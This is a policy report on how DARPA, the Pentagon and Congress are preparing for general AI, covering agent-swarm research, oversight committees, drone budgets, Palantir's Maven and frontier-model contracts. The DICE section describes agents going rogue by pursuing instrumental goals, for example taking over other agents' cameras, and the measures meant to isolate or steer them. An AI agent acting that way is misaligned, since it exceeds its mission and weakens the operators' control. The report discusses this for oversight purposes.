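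The 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted are the best evidence that the systems work, since planted flaws reflect what the organisers thought to plant. The results do not show how much the language models contributed compared with the older tools around them. The task also suited the method unusually well, because a computer can check whether an input crashes a program and whether a patch stops the crash. Nobody has an equally quick way to check whether an agent has understood a commander's intent. Attackers can also use tools that find flaws, a danger Turek had in mind when he warned in DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks new directions* (2023) that broadly capable models open up "a large attack surface".

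### Large groups of AI agents

In June 2026 DARPA invited proposals for a three-year programme on agents that cooperate without a central controller. The call, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), notes that when several agents work together today, one program usually hands out the tasks and collects the results. That program struggles as the group grows, and if an enemy disables it or cuts its communications, the whole group stops.

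DICE would instead attach a small piece of software, an adaptor, to every agent. DARPA suggests an auction as one way for the adaptors to share out work. A user gives a mission to the agents within reach. Each agent bids for any part it can do and passes on the rest. If an agent later fails, its neighbours auction its task again while the other agents carry on.

| Phase | Length | Agents | Messages | Evaluation |
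|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 500 | 5,000 | Comparison with centrally controlled groups |
| 2 | 15 months | 5,000 | 50,000 | Contests between teams |
| 3 | 12 months | 100,000 | 1 million | Contests between teams |

The targets allow ten messages per agent in every phase. A group of 100,000 agents has about five billion possible pairs, so nearly all pairs will never communicate directly, and each agent has to work out which few others matter to its task.

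The adaptor also has to keep its agent in role. With an open-weight model, researchers can compare its internal activity with and without an assigned role, then use the difference to steer it back if it drifts. With a closed model, they can edit the agent's memory, restrict its tools, or set up rewards and penalties. By the last phase, an agent should keep to its role for 10,000 steps while an adversary feeds it misleading information.

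DARPA also wants the group to survive "agents going rogue by developing instrumental goals misaligned with mission". An instrumental goal is a goal an agent pursues as a means to its task. For example, an agent ordered to watch a road might try to take control of other agents' cameras. The group would track each agent's reputation and isolate the ones that misbehave, whether an enemy has taken them over or they have gone wrong on their own.

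The programme's two aims conflict, because DARPA wants agents that invent courses of action nobody planned but also wants their joint behaviour to remain predictable. Without a central controller, there is no obvious place from which a person could stop the group, so human control would depend on the adaptors working across thousands of machines. DARPA will test this only in simulation, and proposals were not due until late August 2026.

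DICE belongs to the renamed Information Processing Techniques Office. J.F. Mergen, the office's deputy director, cited "the explosive movement of AI" among the changes that made this a turning point, according to DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices*. In its general call for proposals, *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), the office asks for AI that uses much less energy and that soldiers can trust and understand, computer systems that are secure and private by design, and ways to find hidden weaknesses in very large systems such as power grids and supply chains.

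The office adds under the first of those aims that it seeks "to mitigate risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests". Misalignment here means a machine does something other than what people want, even if nobody has attacked it. The call sets no target or budget for this goal. DICE's work on rogue agents and AI Forge's work on control give a better idea of what DARPA means by misalignment.

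### What DARPA's officials have said about general AI

DARPA appears to have no public programme with general AI as its goal. Neither the renamed office's call for proposals nor the AI Forge guide names it as an aim. DICE comes closest, since DARPA hopes a group of agents will have abilities that none of its members has. But other organisations would have trained the models in the group.

Winchell has discussed DARPA's relationship with the frontier developers, but not when general AI might arrive. The most direct statement on that came at the 2023 question session, apparently from Kathleen Fisher, who then headed the information office. (The record does not label the speakers, but a colleague later credited "Kathleen" with the answer.) She called talk of being just short of general AI "a bit more optimistic than reality", because making models larger would not fix some very hard problems.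 Her examples included problems whose difficulty grows exponentially with their size, and the halting problem, the mathematical result that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. These limits are real, but they also apply to people, so they are an argument against a machine that can solve everything and hardly one against a machine that only has to match skilled humans.

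In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (March 2024), Turek gave a more careful argument about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models with more data will keep becoming more intelligent. Researchers have measured steady improvement in how well models predict the next fragment of text as the models grow. Believers in scaling also argue that a model must build an internal picture of the world to predict text extremely well, and that this picture will make it intelligent. Turek was sceptical that this guaranteed anything like human-level intelligence, and thought new algorithms would be critical. He also said he did not know where the ceiling was, and that he had never been less certain about the right technical approach.

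By August 2026 the emphasis had changed. In his slides for a conference on dialogue systems, Marge put the phrase "recursive self-improvement" beside two models released that February, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Many researchers use the phrase for an AI system that improves itself and then uses each improvement to make more, perhaps faster and faster. Marge may have meant something milder. He also used the phrase for an experimental agent from 2025, which he compared with 3-Lisp, a 1982 programming language whose programs can inspect and change how they run. A program can do that without becoming more intelligent. The slide shows that DARPA is following the subject, but not that it expects runaway progress.

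### Whether DARPA can foresee surprises from models it does not build

Critics of this policy can point out that DARPA exists to prevent strategic surprise, and that the next such surprise may well come from a frontier model. Companies see what their models can do months before anyone else, and because DARPA builds none, it has to wait for the companies to tell it. At the 2023 session, an official conceded that DARPA lacked "full transparency" on Gemini, the model Google was then preparing.

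The forecasts from that session support the critics. One official thought progress at the frontier was slowing a little, partly because of a chip shortage, and that this gave DARPA some breathing space. Another answer was that AI would help people write routine code faster but would not automate programming, and that it seemed inconceivable that good programmers would lose their jobs in the foreseeable future. Less than three years later, Marge told his audience that model releases were accelerating, and he listed models under self-improvement. The breathing space had not lasted, though the prediction about jobs may still hold.

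Building a model might not have helped DARPA, since people inside the AI companies have also disagreed about how fast the technology would move. To keep a model at the frontier, DARPA would have to spend much of its budget copying what several companies already do, and it would learn mainly about its own model. It would still not know what a Chinese laboratory was running, which is the kind of surprise that worries DARPA most.

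In 2023, DARPA's answer was to stay flexible by stopping programmes that industry overtook and designing others, like the AI Cyber Challenge, so that better models could replace the old ones. This helps the agency react quickly to an advance but gives it no warning. AI Forge might provide some warning, since its researchers will work with the companies' staff and models. For that, DARPA would need to see new models before their release, and credits for models already on sale would not be enough. Nothing in AI Forge's published terms obliges a company to show its unreleased models.

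## How the Pentagon and Congress are preparing for general AI

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for general AI and has put a committee of the Pentagon's most senior officials in charge. The Pentagon's own strategy and budget requests focus mostly on deploying existing AI quickly and buying large numbers of drones. Its leaders may doubt that general AI is near, or they may plan to buy it from the companies they expect to build it.

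### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 told the secretary of defence to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. In his earlier bill, Rounds (2025) had put "artificial general intelligence" in the committee's name, but Congress kept the phrase only in the duties. The text on AGORA gives the committee six:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including any that approach or reach general AI
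- forecast which technologies could lead there, from frontier models and agents to chips modelled on the brain
- assess how adversaries may use AI, and whether they are pursuing general AI
- analyse how advanced AI would affect military networks, doctrine, training and commanders
- write a strategy for adopting it, covering human override, staff, money and infrastructure
- develop defences against an adversary that has it

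The deputy secretary of defence co-chairs the committee with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The other members include the second-in-command of each service, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the head of the renamed AI office. DARPA has no seat, although the under secretary for research, Emil Michael, oversees the agency. Few of the members are AI specialists, but they can move money and change doctrine, which a panel of specialists could not.

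The committee must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report. The law ends the committee on 31 December 2027.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public evidence by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, and no announcement appears to have followed. The law does not require an announcement, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget, and even if it started on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues fear that its members will hand the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off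 the difficult disagreements. They also note that the Pentagon has used such committees before to advance its work on software and autonomous systems, so the format can work if the people in charge take an interest.

In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth with questions for the committee and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. The letter, published in full in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), is almost entirely about China. He asked how well the United States can predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release, and whether it could find a secret Chinese data centre. He also asked whether AI that does AI research could give one country an "enduring" lead.

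Banks was worried about strategic surprise. He cited DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that "caught much of our national security community by surprise" in 2025. DeepSeek published its models, so American officials learned of them when everyone else did. They would get no public notice of a secret project. Banks acknowledged that several of his questions were for the intelligence agencies, and he suggested that the committee tell those agencies what to look for.

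The White House has since started a similar exercise. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report. Its subjects include standards for advanced models and risks to banks, power and water, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Michael is one of its vice chairs, so he belongs to both groups. The two reports should arrive within weeks of each other.

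### The proposed AGI Preparedness Initiative

Some members of Congress want a permanent staff for this work. In August 2025 a House member filed an amendment that would have had a Pentagon office study the developers' own safety policies and talk to them about what their models might soon be able to do (House Rules Committee, 2025). In March 2026 With Honor, a veterans' advocacy group, made two related proposals in its *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026). It wanted the Pentagon's AI office to deal with threats from general AI, and the Pentagon's annual report on China's military to cover Chinese progress towards general AI.

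Pat Harrigan, a Republican representative from North Carolina, made the most detailed proposal in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the AI office. The office would run wargames about crises involving general AI and write plans for responding to them, including how to work with AI developers and the owners of large computing centres. It would also look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers and plan how to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from foreign spies, possibly borrowing from the rules that protect nuclear secrets.

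A separate group of analysts would follow China's progress and keep a classified database of its military AI programmes. The office and DARPA would run secret research on countermeasures. Every general and admiral would take a course that covered progress towards general AI. Harrigan also wanted the office to assess whether the Pentagon should develop general AI itself in a secure central project, but the amendment would pay only for the assessment.

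The staffing rules respond to a weakness that the steering committee shares. At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate degree in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and staff would spend at least 90 days at leading AI laboratories. These posts would be hard to fill because the same people can earn far more at the laboratories. The amendment would require an annual report on how many posts were empty and how the pay compared.

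Unlike section 1535, the amendment defines general AI, as a system that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide variety of fields, such as cyber attack, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and self-improvement. The list focuses more on dangerous abilities than on general cognitive ones, so a model could qualify despite a poor long-term memory. The office would also have to define several tiers of general AI for the Pentagon's use.

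Harrigan proposed all this for the fiscal 2027 defence act. The House Rules Committee, which decides what members may offer on the floor, allowed more than 300 amendments, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. The House passed its version of the act in July, as ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* reported. But the House and Senate had not agreed on a final text by mid-November, and Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with the spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The initiative therefore had no legal force at that point, whether or not the House had accepted it. Other provisions in the two chambers' drafts concern existing AI, and cover AI incident reporting, large-scale use of agents and competition among suppliers.

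### A strategy based on speed

In his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth focused mainly on getting AI into use. He set up seven projects, including drone swarms, AI agents for managing battles and GenAI.mil, and told the department to be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "speed wins" and that the Pentagon had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

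That sentence is hard to reconcile with section 1535, which calls for guardrails and ways for people to override advanced AI. Imperfect alignment may be tolerable in a program that drafts contracts, because a person can catch the mistakes, but it is much less tolerable in a system that can do most of a staff's work faster than the staff can check it. The memorandum can leave open how much misalignment is tolerable while the Pentagon has only today's models, but a policy for general AI would have to settle it.

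The Pentagon's research priorities are similarly practical. In November 2025 Michael cut its list of critical technology areas from fourteen to six. The six are applied AI (putting AI to work), biomanufacturing, logistics under attack, quantum technology, directed-energy weapons and hypersonic missiles. General AI is not on the list.

Trump added to the pressure with a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026. It gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. The Pentagon has much longer to work out how to assess those models, a task that section 1533 of the same defence act gives to a separate team.

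| Deadline | Task | Ordered by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2026 | Revise buying procedures so that new models arrive quickly | Trump's memorandum |
| 31 January 2027 | Report to Congress on advanced and general AI | Section 1535 |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish a standard method for assessing AI models | Section 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess the major AI systems in use | Section 1533 |

A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, and the term excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues observe that the Pentagon might give its most powerful systems to only a few people, which could exempt them from the required assessment. The first general AI in military hands could easily be exempt too.

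### The request for autonomous weapons

The biggest sums are for drones. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops and buys drones and other weapons that can operate with little human control. It had about $225 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration asked for about $55 billion for fiscal 2027.

The comparison exaggerates the change, because the group was only one of many offices working on autonomy. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget plan allocated $13.4 billion to autonomy as a whole, according to Axios (2026), though $55 billion is still about four times that.

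The group is unlikely to get it. The administration put $53.6 billion for drones into a separate $350 billion package, so nearly all of the group's increase appears to depend on that package. The administration wanted to pass it through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but appropriators in both chambers disliked the plan. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve the Pentagon's aims, which need steady annual increases.

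The Senate committee's Republicans instead moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary spending bill. Their version gives the autonomous warfare group an additional $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about a twentieth of the request but more than ten times the group's 2026 budget.

Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and will take over in January. That leaves little time for a bill that relies on Republican votes. By early December the package seemed to have no way forward, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. Congress had not agreed on total defence spending either, so the group had no final figure.

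### Doubt about general AI, or a plan to buy it

The Pentagon's funding requests fit the view that it doubts general AI is near. It asked for a very large sum for drones and nothing comparable for general AI, and the one committee responsible for the subject has no money of its own. The head of DARPA's information office was openly sceptical in 2023. If Hegseth and his staff expected general AI within two or three years, one might expect them to say so when asking Congress for money, since the threat of a rival's breakthrough has helped persuade Congress before.

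But a department that expected a company to build general AI would not need to pay for its development. It would want to buy new models quickly and have somewhere secure to run them. The Pentagon is trying to arrange both. Besides Hegseth's 30-day target and Trump's procurement order, the administration's package included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, about as much as for drones. Cameron Stanley, who runs the AI office, said in September 2026 that he wanted to "harness" the "commercial dominance" of American frontier developers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He was speaking about the Pentagon's overall use of AI and did not predict when general AI would arrive.

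The drone request is weak evidence for either view. An army with general AI would still need drones, probably in greater numbers, because it would have more software able to direct them. Spending on infrastructure doesn't require a belief in general AI, since today's models also need computers, and need more of them as more people use them.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the Pentagon expects commercial models to keep improving and wants to use each one as it comes out. This policy works fairly well whether or not the models become general AI. Officials who disagree about when general AI will arrive can also support the same budget, and the Pentagon may well have no settled view on the question. Section 1535 should make it harder to avoid having one, because the committee's report must cover the forecast path towards general AI and the resources the department would need. However,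 the Pentagon could put the most revealing parts in a classified annex.

### Whether planning for general AI is a distraction

Jim Mitre, who helped to set up the Pentagon's AI office and now works at the research organisation RAND, thinks the government should prepare for general AI now. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), he says he does not know how AI will develop over the next five years, but he calls general AI plausible and thinks its consequences would be serious enough to justify planning. He also says that technologists who warn about general AI often know little about national security, while many security officials don't know where the technology is heading, and he thinks planning could close this gap.

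Critics consider preparing for general AI a distraction. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness*, a digest of opposing opinions, reports their view that chasing general AI threatens America's real competitive edge. Their best argument is probably that any war in the next few years will be fought largely with tools that exist or nearly exist, and that a vice chief of staff who spends time on brain-like chips has less time for jammed drones. Because section 1535 doesn't define general AI, the committee could also spend a lot of time arguing about what it is supposed to be planning for.

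So far, planning for general AI has taken too little effort to hold back the use of current tools. Stanley said in September that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, and that only about 80,000 people in the department had used AI before it. Those figures don't measure how useful the tools are, but they suggest that planning for the future hasn't kept the department from adopting them. A few meetings a year would waste little effort even if general AI turned out to be decades away.

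Harrigan's initiative would cost more, and the objection applies more strongly to it. The office that runs GenAI.mil would also have to recruit scarce specialists, write war plans and organise courses for every general and admiral. It might do both its existing job and the new one badly. A separate office would avoid this problem, but the people who buy and run AI might never read its plans.

Much of this work would be useful with or without general AI. Commanders need a way to overrule AI agents, and the Pentagon needs to test what it buys. A smaller part of the work is specific to general AI, and adopting current tools does little to prepare for it. For example, a department could give every staff officer a chatbot and still have no plan for a rival stealing the weights of the country's most capable model.

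## What defence contractors and AI laboratories each build

No large defence contractor has released a frontier model, and none is publicly known to be training one. The contractors compete for military work, and their AI products mostly either do one kind of task or use another company's general model inside military software. The companies competing to develop general AI also sell to armed forces, so the two groups are easy to confuse.

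A contractor might be training a large model in secret, but its rivals would probably notice, because the work would require a huge number of advanced chips and many of the few researchers that the AI companies are trying to hire.

### Who trains general models

A company can train a general model from scratch, adapt one that someone else trained, or build software and weapons that use one.

| Group | Firms | Example of a product | Work with general models |
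|---|---|---|---|
| Established contractors | Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman, BAE Systems | Morfius X-Rotor, a counter-drone system | Use or adapt other companies' models |
| Newer defence firms | Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI, Helsing | Maven Smart System, a command platform | Build systems around other companies' models, and train narrow ones |
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Gemini, a general model | Train them |

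Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman together receive about a third of the money the Pentagon commits to contracts each year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). BAE Systems is the largest British contractor. These companies mainly make aircraft, missiles, ships and radars. Lockheed Martin says its Morfius X-Rotor can disable 50 enemy drones in one flight and return to fly again. A weapon like that needs good software for finding and following drones, but the software doesn't need to handle unrelated subjects such as contract law. Established contractors also use general models for office work and programming. For example, Meta said in 2024 that Lockheed Martin was using Meta's open-weight Llama models to write code and analyse data.

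The newer firms present themselves as technology companies and train their own AI models, mostly for narrow tasks such as recognising a vehicle or flying a jet. Anduril makes autonomous weapons. Shield AI makes software that flies aircraft without a pilot, and in 2021 it bought Heron Systems, whose program had won DARPA's simulated dogfight the year before. Helsing, a German company, makes strike drones and AI for fighter aircraft. Venture capitalists put about $49 billion into defence technology in 2025, up from $27 billion in 2024, but the money went to many companies with different products.

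Frontier developers sell the armed forces versions of their civilian products, as Google did with Gemini on GenAI.mil. When Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, compared their models in March 2026, he pointed to strengths the companies had developed for civilian customers. He praised Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex for programming, and thought Google's access to video might help with robotics.

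### How the Maven Smart System works

Palantir's Maven Smart System shows how the work divides. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The platform combines information that staff used to collect from eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

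CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the platform in most detail. A strike can go through it as follows:

1. The platform takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it had 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that might be a target.
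3. An analyst checks what the models have found and confirms or corrects the label.
4. A user selects a target, and the platform ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. An officer reviews the options and either authorises the strike or passes it up for further approval, as Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* explains.
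6. Users watch the strike through the same platform and assess the damage.

The general model sits in a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. The model can answer analysts' questions in ordinary language, summarise documents, look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its model Claude did this work in Maven from late 2024.

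Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed to choosing targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls it an add-on, because Maven could already combine data and assess damage without it, and says it did not recommend targets directly. But according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations. Both accounts may be right, because a language model can turn a commander's request for every radar station in a region into a search of a database that people and other software have compiled. The model would then affect what the commander sees without judging what to attack.

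The model can also be removed. In March 2026, after the Pentagon told its forces to stop using Claude, a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Marines would not use it within Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Replacing it takes longer than removing it. Michael said that fitting a new model into a classified system took a lot of work, and that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one supplier.

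### What Maven has achieved, and what people decide

The best public evidence of Maven's value comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. Using the platform, a team of about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most or all of these exercises took place before Claude was added to the platform, so the gain probably came much more from combined data and narrow vision models than from general AI.

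The evidence for the language models is weaker. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, the two gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but no independent test has confirmed either figure. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. The number of targets struck also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were available.

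Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, but how much protection this gives depends on what those people can check. During the war, a US missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 175 people, according to Defense One. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base but had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change.

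Defense One concludes that Maven let the staff choose targets faster than they could verify them. That is plausible but unproven, since an old record could also have misled a slower team. Either way, a person who approves a target using the same wrong record as the software is unlikely to catch the mistake. By November 2026, Palantir was promoting its software as a way to protect civilians. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects this to the company's need for support in a divided Washington.

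### SpaceX

SpaceX is the hardest company to classify because it has a large defence business and is also competing to develop general AI. It launches satellites for the US military and intelligence agencies and sells them communications services. In February 2026 it bought xAI, the frontier developer that trains the Grok models.

If a defence contractor is a company that sells mainly to armed forces, SpaceX still isn't one. Most of its revenue comes from Starlink, its satellite internet service, whose customers are mainly civilian. A looser definition that covers any company with large military contracts would include SpaceX, but also Google and Microsoft. The claim that defence contractors are racing to build general AI would then be true, but mostly because the definition had changed.

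It is more useful to ask who paid for Grok and what it was for. xAI developed it as a public chatbot, with money from investors. xAI unveiled a government version in July 2025, after winning a Pentagon contract and before SpaceX owned xAI. The merger will make it harder to tell who paid for future models, because SpaceX can now spend its profits from military launches on training, and outsiders can't easily trace them. SpaceX can also offer the Pentagon both a model and the satellite link that carries it to remote units. SpaceX would be a clear example of a contractor building general AI if the Pentagon paid it to train a general model to military requirements, but there is no public sign of such a contract.

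### What the Pentagon buys from frontier developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to develop ways of using AI agents in national-security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Their models were to run on platforms the Pentagon already had, including Maven (TechRepublic, *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*). The contracts therefore paid for prototypes that used the companies' models rather than for a new frontier model.

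The public learned little else about the terms until September 2026, when a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act produced more than 400 pages of contract records, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on its missions, threats and plans for AI. In return, the companies would comment on its AI strategy, explain how their models performed and forecast where the technology was going. They would also take part in tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined crisis.

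In one clause, the companies agreed to forecast the risks of their next models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". This matters particularly for a state that fears a surprise from a model it did not build. The published terms of DARPA's AI Forge contain no such duty. The clause would give the Pentagon a company's own account of its products, but not a chance to test them.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She said the companies' past forecasts had offered little evidence and had emphasised risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race. The Brennan Center for Justice is similarly concerned that companies help shape how the government buys, tests and oversees technology they profit from. These objections are a good reason for the Pentagon to check the forecasts, but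 without the forecasts it would know even less about models that only their developers have seen.

A later version of OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, let the company place its own engineers with military units, including combatant commands. Another document asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that would rarely decline a military request, but whether that document was ever in force is unclear. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that a government lawyer first confirmed it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it was a draft and that the company rejected the wording. Even if it was only a draft, it shows that the Pentagon wanted to adapt the behaviour of a commercial model, which is much cheaper than training a new one.

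On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) adds Oracle. Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, is on neither list. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, and some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts.

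These companies supply different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX train frontier models, while Oracle and Amazon Web Services mainly provide the computers that run them. Nvidia's agreement covers its open Nemotron models, not its chips. Reflection, a start-up, also makes open models. Microsoft and Amazon had worked on classified systems for years, and Newsmax found it unclear whether the new agreements changed much for them.

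### How military money compares with private investment

The four awards of July 2025 add up to $800 million at most. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. The awards equal about 0.11% of that:

4 × $200 million ÷ $725 billion ≈ 0.0011

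| Sum | Amount | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Four awards of July 2025, at their maximum | $0.8 billion | 0.11% |
| DARPA's budget for one year | about $4 billion | 0.55% |
| Pentagon money for nine AI firms in the last fiscal year | over $5.8 billion | 0.8% |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure, requested for fiscal 2027 | $46 billion | 6.3% |

At $725 billion a year, the four companies together would invest the equivalent of DARPA's annual budget about every two days. The third row comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which counted the money set aside for nine companies with links to the Pentagon's AI office. That total covers much more than frontier models.

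The comparison has several weaknesses. OpenAI's contract runs for two years, and if the other three do too, the awards come to $400 million a year, or about 0.06% of a year's investment. Only Google is in both groups of companies. The $200 million is also a ceiling, and the Pentagon may never spend that much. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI's largest publicly recorded federal payout was a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command. Public records leave out some military spending, so the real total may be higher.

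The biggest weakness is that the $725 billion covers more than the cost of training AI models. Most of it buys data centres and the equipment inside them, which last for years. The companies also use these computers to answer customers' requests, rent them to other businesses, and run search engines and social networks. Amazon's total also includes warehouses.

Suppose a company pays $10 billion for computers that last five years, so that they cost it $2 billion a year. It then uses a quarter of them for three months to train a model. The computing for that model costs:

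$2 billion × ¼ × ¼ = $125 million

That is just over 1% of what the company invested. Electricity, salaries and failed experiments would raise the cost, perhaps several times over. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and the best models of 2026 probably cost far more. Still, the price of a single model is much closer to a defence budget than the investment totals suggest.

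Total computing power is a better guide to who can keep developing models. A company with a lot of it can run many experiments, train another model when one performs poorly, and serve enough customers to pay for the next.

### What the companies compete for

Contractors mainly compete for a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it its own budget line and makes its funding more secure. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform for fiscal 2027. Palantir also has an Army agreement worth up to $10 billion, according to Income Magazine's *Pentagonul adoptă sistemul AI al Palantir ca program oficial al armatei americane*. The Pentagon is known to have paid Palantir at least $1.4 billion since 2008.

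The Pentagon increasingly buys through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules and leave almost everything open to negotiation, including who owns the data. A company whose prototype succeeds can go straight to a production contract without competing again, under a provision of the defence act for fiscal 2016. A company may accept a small prototype contract, even at a loss, because it could lead to a much larger one. The Pentagon signed about 7,400 of these agreements in 2024, worth $18 billion. Frank Kendall, who once ran Pentagon acquisition, told the Bulletin that they could speed up buying but were also ideal for sweetheart deals.

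Palantir and the frontier developers also compete over who matters more to the customer. Palantir says its software works with any suitable model. If several models are about equally good, the Pentagon can replace one without retraining its officers on a new platform, and Palantir keeps the customer. If one model becomes much better than the rest, its developer can ask for more money or stricter terms. Progress toward general AI could strengthen the developers' position, since a more capable model might do some of the work that now needs Palantir's software.

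The military is a minor customer for AI developers. Lauren Dailey, who helped the Pentagon's innovation unit buy from technology companies, said in 2021 that in Silicon Valley the Defense Department was "not even an important minority buyer". The developers compete mostly for investors, researchers and civilian customers, and each wants the most capable model because it attracts all three. Military work also gives them influence over policy and some protection if general AI becomes a matter of national security, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much these benefits affect their decisions.

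Military contracts could still influence what the developers build. The 2025 contracts were intended to produce "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas including autonomous systems, and engineers who work beside soldiers will learn what soldiers want. So far, the contracts are too small to explain why these companies are trying to build general AI, which they would be doing even without the Pentagon.

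### Whether a defence programme could train a frontier model alone

DARPA could not fund training runs for frontier AI models within its present budget without giving up much of its other work. The Pentagon as a whole could afford them, because its budget is nearly $1 trillion a year and one run costs a small fraction of that. Few other defence ministries could pay for more than an occasional run.

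Besides money, the programme would need a very large data centre, but the $46 billion request for AI infrastructure had stalled in Congress along with the drone money. It would also need researchers who know how to train such a model. Much of what they know comes from failed experiments that their employers never published. The Pentagon would have to recruit these people from companies that pay far more, or spend years repeating their mistakes.

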